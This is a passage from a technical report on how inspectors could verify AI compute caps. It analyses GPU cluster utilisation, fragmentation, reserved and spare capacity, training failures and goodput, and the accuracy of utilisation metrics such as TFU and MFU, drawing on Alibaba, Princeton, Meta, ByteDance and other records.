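Li and colleagues measured the first three causes together by asking how many idle GPUs would be unable to serve jobs of different shapes. The table gives the unusable share of idle GPUs:

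| GPUs in the job | 8 CPUs per GPU | 12 CPUs per GPU | 16 CPUs per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | not tested |
| 4 | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| 8 | 17% | 22% | 28% |

Stranding was the main obstacle for the four-GPU jobs and for eight-GPU jobs with modest CPU needs. A shortage of CPUs was the main obstacle for eight-GPU jobs that needed 16 CPUs per GPU. It was also the main obstacle for single-GPU jobs, even though they needed few CPUs, because they can use any free GPU whose machine has enough free CPUs.

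In the worst case, fragmentation made 28% of the idle GPUs, about 9,000, unusable for eight-GPU jobs. That was less than 6% of the whole cluster. These figures imply that roughly 32,000 GPUs were idle, and the other 23,000 could have run eight-GPU jobs immediately.

The CPU shortage may also be less of a barrier than it looks. Median CPU utilisation was 31%, so many reserved CPUs were probably doing little. Alibaba also runs CPU-only jobs on its GPU servers, and on 80% of the servers those jobs use more CPU cores than the GPU jobs do. An operator that badly wanted the idle GPUs could probably move some CPU-only jobs elsewhere or let a job run with fewer CPUs.

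Operators can recover stranded GPUs by moving jobs together. Zhou and Wu distinguish between avoidable and forced fragmentation. Two half-full servers are avoidable, because moving the jobs from one to the other leaves an empty server. But if a job has two parts that need five GPUs each, it leaves three GPUs over on each of two servers wherever the scheduler puts it. (Smaller jobs could still use those GPUs.)

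Alibaba's software routinely consolidates jobs in this way. It divides the cluster into groups of 500 servers and searches for moves that would empty a server. If the destination is full, the software tries to move a job off that server too, in a chain of up to three steps. The new copy of a job starts before the old one stops, so users notice no interruption. Choosing the moves takes less than two minutes. In a replay of two months of records, the moves reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2%.

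A determined operator could probably do better. Alibaba's users had labelled 40% of tasks as "locked", meaning too important to the business to move. The company could waive this rule, since it isn't a physical limit.

The number of partly filled servers is a common measure of fragmentation. *Kant* (2025), which describes another scheduling system, recommends reading this count alongside job sizes. If most training jobs need four or eight GPUs, a server with four free is more useful than one with three.

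Zhang and Liao calculate that even if Alibaba emptied the whole cluster, only 30.8% of its machines would have enough GPUs to host an eight-GPU job, although those machines contain 74.3% of the GPUs. The other GPUs are in smaller machines, mostly with one or two GPUs each, which suit small inference services better than large training runs.

### Large jobs and network switches

Each access switch in Alibaba's network connects 32 to 64 servers, or roughly 256 to 512 GPUs. Traffic between switches passes through further layers, where a job gets less bandwidth, so users with large jobs often ask for all their GPUs to be under one switch. Li and colleagues tested how many more jobs of 128 or 256 GPUs the cluster could fit, with and without this requirement. Each job needed 12 CPUs per GPU.

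| GPU model | 128 GPUs, any switches | 128 GPUs, one switch | 256 GPUs, any switches | 256 GPUs, one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Mixed models allowed | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

(XPU-A is the study's pseudonym for a chip from a vendor other than Nvidia.)

The cluster had room for 32 jobs of 128 H20s each, but only 17 when each job had to stay under one switch. For A100s, the number fell from eight to zero. The cluster was already busy with other jobs. Its roughly 26,000 H20s, 16.9% of the fleet, could have fit around 200 of these 128-chip jobs if they had all been idle.

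The A100s may still have been usable for large jobs. In Alibaba's benchmark, GPUs under one switch had 27% more bandwidth for combining their results than GPUs spread across switches. A job spread across switches would therefore take 27% longer if it did nothing but exchange data, and real training would slow down less because it spends much of its time on arithmetic. A developer trying to exceed a cap could accept this slowdown, even if a company paying for GPU time may prefer to wait for a better placement.

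The largest training runs have to use several switches anyway. One generative-AI job in the records used more than 2,000 GPUs at once, at least four times as many as one switch can connect, and over 800,000 GPU-hours in total. At an H100's peak, 800,000 GPU-hours would come to $2.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which is above the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty, although real utilisation would be lower.

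The switch condition could therefore greatly change an inspector's estimate. An H20 peaks at 148 TFLOP/s in 16-bit, so a single job of 128 H20s at 35% utilisation would perform $1.7\times10^{22}$ operations in 30 days. The 4,096 H20s in all 32 jobs would together perform $5.5\times10^{23}$, more than five times MIRI's limit on post-training. The placement test doesn't show how well one run would work across all 4,096, but it gives no reason to treat them as permanently separate.

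### Reserved capacity

Alibaba's departments reserve more GPUs than they usually need. They told Li and colleagues that they wanted enough for daily peaks and special events, plus backups in case of failures. Spare machines for large training runs serve a similar purpose. The idle time from such reserves has little to do with fragmentation, since the GPUs may be usable but already set aside for someone.

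The company responded by selling the idle time at a lower price. High-priority jobs get guaranteed GPUs, while low-priority jobs cost less but must give up their GPUs when a high-priority job needs them. The average allocation ratio was 68% with high-priority jobs alone and 93% with low-priority jobs included.

When allocation rose from 68% to 93%, the same chips provided about 37% more allocated GPU-hours ($0.93/0.68\approx1.37$). Over a 30-day month, 1,000 GPUs would provide 669,600 allocated hours instead of 489,600. In a fleet the size of Alibaba's, the extra 25 percentage points are equivalent to 28,000 to 39,000 GPUs, depending on whether the fleet is measured at the beginning or end of the records. The gain was larger on some of the best chips. Allocation of H800s rose from 55% to 87%, a relative increase of 58%.

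Part of this capacity comes from a system Alibaba calls Standby, which lets a department mark an online service as temporarily unneeded in return for a rebate. The software then puts the service to sleep and lends its GPUs to low-priority jobs. Standby capacity peaked around midnight at up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which probably means about 10,000 GPUs at once, since the records are hourly. On average, low-priority jobs used 90% of the GPU time available through Standby.

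When the department wants its GPUs back, the low-priority job has up to 60 seconds to save its work and stop. Evictions took 13 seconds on average, and 95% finished within 48 seconds. A training job can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, so it loses only the work done since then. Even so, 94% of training jobs ran at high priority, presumably because their owners disliked interruptions. Nearly all offline inference ran at low priority.

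For a compute cap, the quick evictions matter more than the rise in allocation. Even at a reported allocation ratio of 93%, Alibaba could clear the low-priority jobs in about a minute and make their GPUs available to a large training run, without changing the ratio. A high ratio is therefore poor evidence that a developer has no room for a prohibited job.

Allocated GPUs aren't necessarily working. Zhang and Liao found that 52.7% of executions with a status label never became ready, meaning the job got its GPUs but didn't finish starting up. They counted executions rather than GPU-hours, and many executions were short, so this doesn't mean half the cluster's time was wasted. They also calculated that jobs requested only 43.4% as many GPU-hours as the cluster supplied.

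That figure is hard to reconcile with an allocation ratio of 93%, even though both come from the same data release. The difference probably comes from which tables were used and how a job's hours were counted. For example, Zhang and Liao used a summary of job executions, which doesn't include the Standby status. An inspector would need to settle such definitions in advance, because a twofold difference in allocated hours would be much larger than most of the other uncertainties.

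Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured GPU activity every second for a month at an academic cluster of 756 GPUs (*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*). In jobs lasting at least two hours, GPUs were active for 61% of the time. For 24%, no program was loaded, often because the job was still downloading a model or preparing data, and for 15%, a program was loaded but did almost nothing. For these jobs, allocated hours therefore overstated active hours by about 64%.

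### Workload mix and the cluster average

Once GPUs are running, their average utilisation depends heavily on the type of work. Median SM utilisation for Alibaba's online inference was 6%. Training tasks had the highest utilisation, although Li and colleagues don't give a median for them. Offline inference had much higher utilisation than online inference because it can process data continuously instead of waiting for users.

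The 6% figure combines very different services. Tasks running Qwen, Alibaba's family of large language models, had a median of 26%, while those running BERT, an older and smaller language model, had about 3%.

A GPU with low SM utilisation doesn't always have room for another job. Across Alibaba's online services, generative models used 5% of the SMs but 94% of the GPU memory. A training job could hardly fit in the remaining 6%, so the operator would have to stop or move the service first. Conventional models left more room, using 6% of the SMs and 20% of the memory. Memory use also differs between companies. *Harvest* (2026) cites an inference-only cluster where average memory use was 43% and a language-model development cluster where half the GPUs used more than 75%.

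Utilisation also changes with the time of day and the day of the week. Alibaba's online inference followed its users' daily routine. Training users requested more GPUs by day than at night, but training's SM utilisation stayed fairly steady because long runs continued around the clock. Offline inference was much less busy at weekends. An average for a Tuesday afternoon could therefore differ much from one for a Sunday night, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

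Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs and runs three types of work, with average SM utilisation of 6% for online inference, 33% for offline inference and 60% for training. The first figure is Alibaba's median, used here as an average for simplicity, and the other two are invented.

| Month | Training GPUs | Offline-inference GPUs | Online-inference GPUs | Cluster average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 27.6% |
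| February | 4,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 27.6% |
| March | 2,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 16.8% |
| April | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 49.2% |

From January to February the number of training GPUs doubles, but average utilisation stays the same, because the increase in training raises it by exactly as much as the switch from offline to online inference lowers it. If the training software is equally efficient in both months, the developer does twice as much training in February while reporting the same utilisation.

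The March figure could mislead in the opposite direction. The average is 10.8 points lower than in January, yet the same 2,000 GPUs are training. By April it has almost tripled. The cluster's installed capacity doesn't change, and neither does the amount of training it could do if the operator gave all 10,000 GPUs to one run.

A breakdown by job type would show these changes if the labels were accurate. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether chip readings can identify training without relying on labels. Alibaba's workload mix changed quickly. During the six months, the average number of GPUs per day on one newer method of serving language models rose from 1,041 to 3,841. An inspector who compared the cluster's averages from the beginning and end of the period would be comparing different mixes of work.

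Alibaba's records exclude the pre-training of very large foundation models, the long first stage of training that uses the most compute, because this normally runs on dedicated clusters with the newest hardware. The fragmentation figures may not apply to those clusters. A dedicated cluster that gives nearly all its GPUs to one job should have fewer stranded GPUs, and its average utilisation should be closer to that of training. Even a perfect audit of the shared cluster would therefore miss the runs that a cap on frontier training is mainly meant to limit.

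### A university cluster with long queues

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, studied a much smaller cluster at Princeton University. They published in October 2026 but made their measurements in autumn 2024, covering 7,399 jobs over ten days on 319 A100s. (The hardware they list, 20 servers with two GPUs and 69 with four, adds up to 316. It hardly matters for a study of efficiency, but an inspector counting chips would have to ask about the other three.)

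Overall GPU compute utilisation was 29%, and half the jobs averaged less than 5% SM utilisation. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one GPU and two days for a job that needed several. At Alibaba the median wait was one second. Queue times are therefore not a reliable sign of how heavily the chips are used.

The university's queues arose largely from exclusive reservations. A job that held a GPU kept everyone else off it, even if the job used only a small part of the GPU's capacity. Users also estimated the length of their jobs poorly, which made it harder for the scheduler to plan. Only about 20% of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual time. Completely idle jobs accounted for only 2.8% of reserved GPU time. Most of the unused capacity was in jobs that used their GPUs lightly.

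The work was also very different from Alibaba's. Chemistry and chemical engineering took 61% of the reserved GPU time and computer science took 5%. Only seven jobs used more than one server. The typical research job had about the same SM utilisation as Alibaba's typical online service, so SM utilisation alone is almost no evidence of what a cluster is for.

In one 16-GPU job, which was probably AI training, the GPUs were idle for about one second in every seven while they exchanged data. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest running other jobs during such pauses. This might work for small jobs, but the pauses are too short and too scattered to support a second large training run.

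An inspector wouldn't need to examine any of this for many caps. At peak throughput, 319 A100s would take 116 days to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Alibaba's H20s alone could perform ten times as many in a month. How much of the idle capacity is usable matters much more in a cluster as large as Alibaba's.

### Which idle capacity an inspector should count

An inspector should count a GPU as usable if the operator could bring it into the job in question before the cap period ends, even if that means displacing other work. Schedulers check only whether a new job can start now without disturbing important jobs or breaking users' placement rules. That is the right test for running a business, but a developer that intends to break a cap can change its priorities.

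| Capacity | Job it could serve | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs on loan to low-priority jobs | any job their location allows, including large training runs | evict the current jobs, usually in under a minute |
| Stranded GPUs | small jobs immediately, whole-server jobs later | move other jobs and perhaps unlock some of them |
| GPUs without free CPUs | jobs with light CPU needs immediately, others later | move CPU-only work or reduce the CPU request |
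| GPUs under different switches | large training runs | accept slower communication |
| GPUs serving users at low SM utilisation | training, where the hardware is suitable | stop the service or move it elsewhere |
| Chips with immature software | more jobs as the software improves | adapt programs to the chip |

Software problems can take the most work to fix. Alibaba's XPU-A chips made up 20% of the fleet, or about 31,000 chips, but high-priority jobs occupied only 43% of them. The XPU-A has a higher peak speed than the H20 (203 TFLOP/s against 148), but it initially delivered only 80% of the H20's performance on generative AI because standard programs didn't suit its design. Alibaba's engineers rewrote some key routines, after which the XPU-A matched the H20 on Qwen models and high-priority demand for it rose 2.5-fold. An inspector who had counted the idle XPU-As as unusable would have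 underestimated how much compute Alibaba could soon use.

The answer also depends on the type of cap. Fragmentation is irrelevant to a hardware cap, which counts every chip. It matters little under a period cap, because small jobs also use up the allowance and 95% of Alibaba's idle GPUs could have started a single-GPU job immediately. GPUs that are free only at night should count for the hours when they are free.

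Fragmentation matters most for a cap on training runs, because the GPUs in a run have to work together. An inspector could get very different figures from the same cluster. Alibaba could have started the most demanding eight-GPU jobs immediately on about 23,000 GPUs. If it had stopped all its other work, around 115,000 GPUs would have been available in machines large enough for eight-GPU jobs. Stopping everything would be ruinous for an online retailer, so the realistic figure for Alibaba lies in between. For a company that mainly trains AI models, an inspector should start from the higher figure.

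An operator that wants a lower figure should have to show why particular GPUs can't join a large run. Alibaba's placement test is a useful model for this. The inspector could choose a job size, take a snapshot of the scheduler's records, and calculate how many jobs of that size would fit before and after the operator evicts low-priority work, consolidates servers and drops the one-switch rule.

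## Failures, restarts and spare machines in training logs

The long pre-training runs that Alibaba's records leave out lose capacity in a different way. Nearly all large training is synchronous. Each GPU processes its share of a batch of data, and all of them must combine their results before any can start the next step, so if one GPU breaks, the others can't continue.

Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describe the usual recovery. The timings come from Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*:

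1. Monitoring software detects the fault. This takes about a minute if there is an error message, but a job that hangs silently may wait 30 or 60 minutes for a timeout.
2. The software or an engineer finds the faulty machine and removes it, which takes 2 to 15 minutes for a fault with clear symptoms.
3. A spare machine takes its place.
4. The GPUs reconnect and load the last checkpoint.
5. The job repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint.

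Goodput is the share of cluster time that still advances the job after all these losses. Meta and ByteDance call it effective training time.

### The lost-time formula

A failure can come at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. If $T$ is the checkpoint interval, $R$ the restart time and $M$ the mean time between failures, then

$$\text{lost share}\approx\frac{T/2+R}{M}.$$

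With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a 10-minute restart and a failure every three hours, the job loses on average 25 minutes in every 180, or about 14%. Three hours is realistic, since *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates a 91% probability that GPU faults alone will stop a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs in that time.

The result depends slightly on what $M$ measures. *PHOENIX* (2026) counts only the job's running time between failures as $M$ and adds the disruption to it, so the loss is 25 minutes in 205, or 12%.

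More frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but each one takes time to save. The standard approximation for the best interval is $\sqrt{2\delta M}$, where $\delta$ is the time each save takes and $M$ is the mean time between failures. If a save takes 18 seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval is about 10 minutes. At that interval, the total loss, including time spent saving, falls from about 15% to 11%.

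Larger jobs fail more often because they have more parts that can break. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements of jobs with more than 32 GPUs, in which the time between failures shrank in proportion to the number of GPUs. Doubling the cluster in the example would mean a failure every 90 minutes and a loss of about 28%.

### Fifty-five days on 504 GPUs

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for a much smaller cluster. Lablup, a South Korean software company, helped run 63 servers with eight B200 GPUs each while another company, Upstage, trained a 102-billion-parameter language model. The job used 60 servers and left three as spares. Lablup analysed 55 days of readings taken every 30 seconds and 73 days of operating logs.

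The study counts 17 failure events in the 55 days. Faults in the links between GPUs caused five of them, and memory errors and GPUs dropping off their server caused two each. By a different count, 23 training runs ended abnormally in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours.

Those 23 runs lost an average of 0.98 hours of progress each, or 22.6 hours in total. Reloading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes on average. Together these losses come to about 2.7% of training time. The formula predicts a similar loss, 3.0%, for the main phase, when checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart.

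The actual loss was larger, because a restart often took much longer than the reload. Median downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where automatic retries worked and 3.3 hours in the 17 where people restarted the job, and one manual recovery took 53 hours. Using 3.3 hours as the restart time raises the formula's result to about 8%. Lablup doesn't give an overall goodput figure to compare with this.

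Only four of 12 automatic retry sequences restarted training, and one sequence failed 30 times in a row. Lablup estimates that the unsuccessful sequences wasted 35 "GPU-hours", or 2.7% of training time. These two figures are consistent only if "GPU-hours" means hours of the whole cluster. An inspector who took the unit literally would underestimate the loss by a factor of several hundred.

### Records from larger clusters

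Meta's Llama 3 run, which the company described in 2024, is still a common reference point. It used 16,384 H100s for 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives 419 unexpected interruptions, 78% of them from hardware, and more than 90% effective training time. That is one interruption every 3.1 hours, so each must have taken less than 19 minutes from training on average. Wan and colleagues quote one every 2.78 hours for the same run, probably because that figure includes planned stops.

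Newer records show that a larger cluster doesn't necessarily waste more time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 95% to 97% effective time for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as Llama 3 used. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. But Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a goodput of only 77.0% for a 21.9-day run on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Excluding the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes raises the figure to about 83%.

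The last column of the table shows the number of GPUs multiplied by the average time between interruptions, to compare failure rates per chip. The figure for Meta's 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Run | GPUs in the job | Time between interruptions | Effective time or goodput | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage's model | 480 | 56 hours | not given | 27,000 |
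| Reflection AI's Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 77.0% | 29,000 |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 12 hours | up to 97% | 118,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% | 51,000 |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% | 83,000 |
| Meta at full scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% (calculated) | 30,000 |

The rate per chip varies more than fourfold, partly because operators count different things. Software also affects the rate. On the same ByteDance cluster, a one-month job with a newer model design had an incident about every six hours, twice as often as the dense model in the table. Wan and colleagues attribute the extra rollbacks and restarts to the custom code that such models need.

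Meta calculated its 44% figure rather than measuring it over a long run. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and a synchronous restart takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves eight for training. But at the failure rate of their own 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would have only one failure every 50 minutes, and a 10-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training.

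The 44% figure also leaves out repeated steps. Meta's system writes a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A synchronous job that failed every 18 minutes would often crash before reaching the next checkpoint. In this case the formula gives an impossible loss of about 150%, so it works only when failures are much rarer than checkpoints.

### Busy chips that make no progress

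A GPU repeating lost steps does the same arithmetic as one making new progress, so its SM utilisation, tensor activity and power draw should look the same. In the example with 30-minute checkpoints, chip counters would show training for 170 of every 180 minutes, although only 155 of those minutes advanced the model.

Utilisation can also read high when a GPU is stalled. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes deadlocks in which the usual utilisation reading stayed at 100% while the job made no progress, because a communication routine was still running on the chip. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar effect when slow CPUs held up the GPUs, with most of the reported activity coming from GPUs waiting for one another. Power draw is more informative in these cases, as the B300 figures show.

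| What the GPU is doing | Usual utilisation reading | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, whether on new or repeated steps | 100% | 940–1,040 W |
| Exchanging data with other GPUs | 100% | about 640 W |
| Waiting for training data | 55–100% | about 575 W |
| Stuck in a deadlock | 100% on most GPUs | 190–195 W |
| Idle | 0% | about 135 W |

The scheduler's records can mislead in the same way. On Lablup's cluster, 60-server sessions held the machines for 96.6% of the period, yet only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand reached training. Staff also gave suspect servers small jobs to keep them out of the main job, so a server recorded as allocated may be one that the operator doesn't trust.

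Useful machines can also look idle. ByteDance keeps spares in a low-power sleep mode with their software already installed, so they can join a job quickly. GPUs loading a checkpoint show low utilisation, even though the job can't continue without that work.

### Does repeated work count towards a cap?

A developer's compliance can depend on whether repeated work counts towards the cap. Suppose 10,000 H100s run at 45% MFU whenever training is under way, with the same failures and checkpoints as in the 14% example. In 30 days they perform $1.09\times10^{25}$ operations, but only $9.9\times10^{24}$ of these contribute to the finished model. The run therefore exceeds a cap of $10^{25}$ operations only if repeated work counts.

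Repeated work could be left out of the count for a similar reason to recomputation done to save memory, since neither makes the model more capable. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. Steps lost in a crash don't seem to meet that description. Counting them would also penalise developers with unreliable hardware.

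But a rule that excludes lost steps requires someone to check that they were lost. A developer could save a copy of the model before a supposed crash and continue training it elsewhere, or label a separate experiment as repeated work. Baker and colleagues propose a ceiling on hardware operations per model operation, which could limit such claims if model operations included only surviving steps.

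Whether repeated operations should count probably depends on the type of cap. Under a period cap, they should count like any others. A training-run cap could exclude them, but only if the developer keeps enough evidence for a verifier to check that they were repeats.

### Do spare machines count as capacity?

Operators keep very different proportions of their machines as spares. ByteDance estimates how many machines are likely to fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which came to four for a job on 1,024 machines. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 machines. Reflection AI uses 16 of the 18 servers in each rack for the main job and keeps the other two as spares, which run less important work until they are needed.

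Reflection AI's 6,144 GPUs are exactly enough for 96 racks with 64 GPUs each in use. The same racks would hold another 768 GPUs as spares. At their full 16-bit peak, those spares could perform $10^{24}$ operations, the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban, in under seven days. At the 21% MFU that Reflection AI reached in steady training, it would take about a month. (Spares scattered over 96 racks would exchange data more slowly than GPUs in one rack, so a real run would probably take longer.)

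*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) uses the same hardware-based formula as the European Commission to calculate how much compute a cloud customer has used, and treats the computing power available at a given moment as a separate quantity. An idle spare machine adds nothing to the compute used, but adds its full peak speed to the computing power available.

A hardware cap should therefore include working spares. If it exempted them, a developer with Reflection AI's ratio of spares could hold 11,250 GPUs under a cap of 10,000. Regulators could allow for spares by setting the cap a little higher, or by letting a developer replace a broken chip once an inspector has confirmed its removal. Under a period cap, spares need to count only when they run.

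### How faster recovery raises output

Operators can greatly improve goodput without buying chips. Reflection AI's goodput was 73.2% until a planned relaunch for the final fifth of the training steps. Engineers used the relaunch to adjust alerts and checkpoint frequency and to improve the detection of faulty hardware. Goodput then rose to 92.3% for the remaining 3.4 days, so the same GPUs provided 26% more useful training time per day. The final period was short, so some of the gain may have been luck.

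That improvement would raise a month's useful training on the 10,000 H100s at 45% MFU from $8.4\times10^{24}$ to $1.06\times10^{25}$ operations. A regulator who had set the permitted number of chips based on the first month's goodput would have allowed a breach of the cap in the second month.

Other changes can have effects of similar size:

- ByteDance saves a checkpoint at every step, at a cost of less than 0.9% of training speed, so a crash destroys very little work.
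- *Leto* (2026) reports a test on 64 A100s in which preparing a spare in advance cut initialisation and checkpoint loading from 59 seconds to 35.
- On Lablup's cluster, a storage problem made training take more than eight hours to start. Changes to the data files and storage settings cut this to under eight minutes.

Meta's new method divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its own group restarts, while the others continue with less data per step. The restarted group copies the current model from a healthy one and rejoins. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall from 10 minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the shorter stall raises effective training time from 44% to 80%.

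Goodput also leaves out part of what a cluster would gain from fewer restarts. After each restart, Reflection AI's job took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, and the company counts this slow period as lower MFU rather than lower goodput. These periods reduced average MFU from 21% to 18%, so fewer restarts would raise both MFU and goodput. An inspector who wants to know what a cluster could do next month should assume a goodput close to 100%, whatever the operator achieved last month.

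### Checking a claim of heavy failures

A developer near its cap may have reason to exaggerate its failures, because lost time lowers the estimate of useful compute. If the owner of the 10,000 H100s claimed to have lost 27% of a month, as Reflection AI did before its fixes, that time would be enough for about $3.1\times10^{24}$ operations at 45% MFU, three times the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban.

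Utilisation alone can't show whether the claim is true. A reading of 100% could come from new training, repeated steps, a deadlock or a hidden job, and a low reading could come from a restart or a machine in reserve. An inspector also can't reject the claim as implausible, because at the failure rates in the table, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an interruption every 2.7 to 12 hours.

Failure logs offer more to check, especially where different companies keep different parts of them. Five organisations ran Lablup's cluster, including the cloud operator and the storage supplier. A real crash there left traces in several places. The GPU's driver often recorded a numbered fault code, and at the restart the servers read data from storage at about 230 gigabytes a second in total. Checkpoints appeared as bursts of writes to storage, and Lablup identified 523 of them from storage traffic alone.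 An inspector could compare the time of each claimed crash with that of the last burst before it to calculate how much work the job could have lost.

The training log should then show the same step numbers twice, with closely matching results. ByteDance's engineers use this test after changing their code. They go back several steps and check that the model's error follows exactly the same path. A verifier could repeat a few of the disputed steps from the saved checkpoint, using the method that Scher and Thiergart describe for declared training runs.

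Logs will have gaps even when the operator is honest. Lablup identified 21 failures of individual servers, but fault codes revealed the server and time for only 10. Restart times may explain only a small part of the loss. Reflection AI recorded 103 recoveries with a median of 9.7 minutes, which suggests about 17 hours in total. Its goodput implies that it lost about 80 hours, even excluding the days when it used the cluster for something else. Repeated steps and a few long outages, including power failures that stopped the whole fleet, presumably account for most of the difference, but an inspector would need to see each of them in the records.

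Physical evidence can help verify reported hardware faults. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that inspectors visit sampled chips, compare their serial numbers with the owner's records and read logs stored on the chips. Inspectors could do the same with GPUs that an operator reports as broken, and ask the manufacturer which ones it replaced. However, many interruptions leave no broken part to inspect. Software bugs, operating-system faults and reboots caused about 18% of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. ByteDance also removes whole groups of eight machines when it suspects a fault, although usually only one or two are defective. The others can return to work after testing, so an inspector should check where they went.

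## How accurate utilisation figures are when tested

A developer can honestly report a utilisation figure that is badly wrong. MFU depends on a formula for how many operations a model needs per token, and someone has to update that formula whenever model designs change. Nvidia's engineers found this problem when they reviewed the efficiency of the company's own GPU clusters. Only about 20% of workloads had an MFU figure, so roughly 80% of GPU-hours had none, and some of the figures were far too high.

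The engineers wanted a measure that didn't depend on such formulas. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, derive one from two readings that every recent Nvidia GPU provides. They call it Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), but Nvidia now calls it Tensor FLOP utilisation (TFU). Their tests compare TFU with software-reported MFU and so provide evidence about the accuracy of both.

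### Deriving TFU

The peak speed of a GPU's tensor cores is the number of streaming multiprocessors ($S$) multiplied by the operations each can perform per clock cycle ($k$) and the maximum clock speed ($f_{\max}$). An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, each of which can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, and its tensor cores run at up to 1,830 MHz. Multiplying these gives the commonly quoted peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

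If the tensor cores are working for a share $a$ of cycles and the clock is running at $f$, the chip performs about $S\times k\times a\times f$ operations per second. Dividing this by the peak gives

$$\text{TFU}=a\times\frac{f}{f_{\max}}.$$

$S$ and $k$ cancel, so the calculation needs no information about the model. The clock would have had to run at about 87% of its maximum to explain, on its own, the gap between tensor activity and speed in Nvidia's A100 sample run.

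GPUs lower their clock speed, sometimes by a lot, to limit power use and heat. When Pedersen and colleagues ran only large matrix multiplications on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, or 74% of the maximum. At that speed TFU can't exceed 74%, even if the tensor cores are always busy.

### Sources of error

Padding makes TFU too high. A GPU multiplies matrices in fixed-size blocks called tiles. If a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the software fills the gaps with zeros, and the chip spends time multiplying them. With 128 by 128 tiles, a 1,000 by 1,000 output matrix takes up eight tiles in each direction, so the chip calculates a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, which is 4.9% more work than necessary.

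Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2–3% on average for matrices of at least 4,096 on each side when the sizes were multiples of 128, and about 5% when they weren't. The worst cases were about 9% and 12%, respectively. Padding could add more than 50% for matrices smaller than 512, but large models rarely use matrices that small.

Clock sampling matters much less. The tensor-activity counter averages over the interval between readings, while the clock reading is a snapshot of a speed that changes several times a second. Pedersen and colleagues recorded both every second for 50 minutes on a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, and then discarded readings to imitate slower collection. With one reading every 30 seconds, the 95% confidence interval for average TFU was still no wider than ±0.22 percentage points. (The counter can't average over more than 30 seconds, so operators shouldn't collect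 readings less often than that.)

Operators can easily use the wrong maximum clock speed. An H100's tensor cores run at up to 1,830 MHz, but the rest of the chip can reach 1,980 MHz. An operator who used the higher figure would calculate a TFU of 37% for a chip whose true TFU was 40%. Nvidia hasn't published a separate tensor-core clock speed for the GB200, so Pedersen and colleagues use its general maximum of 2,062 MHz, which reproduces the advertised peak.

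A verifier can't convert a TFU or MFU percentage into operations without knowing the number format. The uncertainty is larger on a GB200 than on an H100, because the GB200's 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak.

Many training runs mix formats. For these, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak:

$$P_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i F_i/P_i}$$

Here $F_i$ is the number of operations in format $i$ and $P_i$ is the chip's peak in that format. If an H100 does half its operations in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, its effective peak is about 1,319 TFLOP/s. TFU doesn't provide $F_i$, so it has to come from the developer's software or from more detailed measurements.

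Even when the number formats were known, TFU was less accurate for shorter ones. Pedersen and colleagues used it to estimate how much faster a GB200 multiplies matrices in shorter formats than in TF32, Nvidia's reduced version of 32-bit. They estimated a speedup of 1.85 times for 16-bit (measured at 1.78), 3.51 times for 8-bit (measured at 3.27) and 6.75 times for 4-bit (measured at 6.10). The overestimate grows from 4% for 16-bit to 11% for 4-bit, though they treat the results as good agreement.

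Finally, TFU leaves out work outside the tensor cores, which can take a large share of the time despite being a tiny share of the operations. *Measure GPU Compute Efficiency at Scale with NVIDIA Tensor Flop Utilization* (NVIDIA, 2026) cites a study of BERT in which matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the training operations but only 61% of the running time. A GPU can therefore have a low TFU while busy with other necessary steps.

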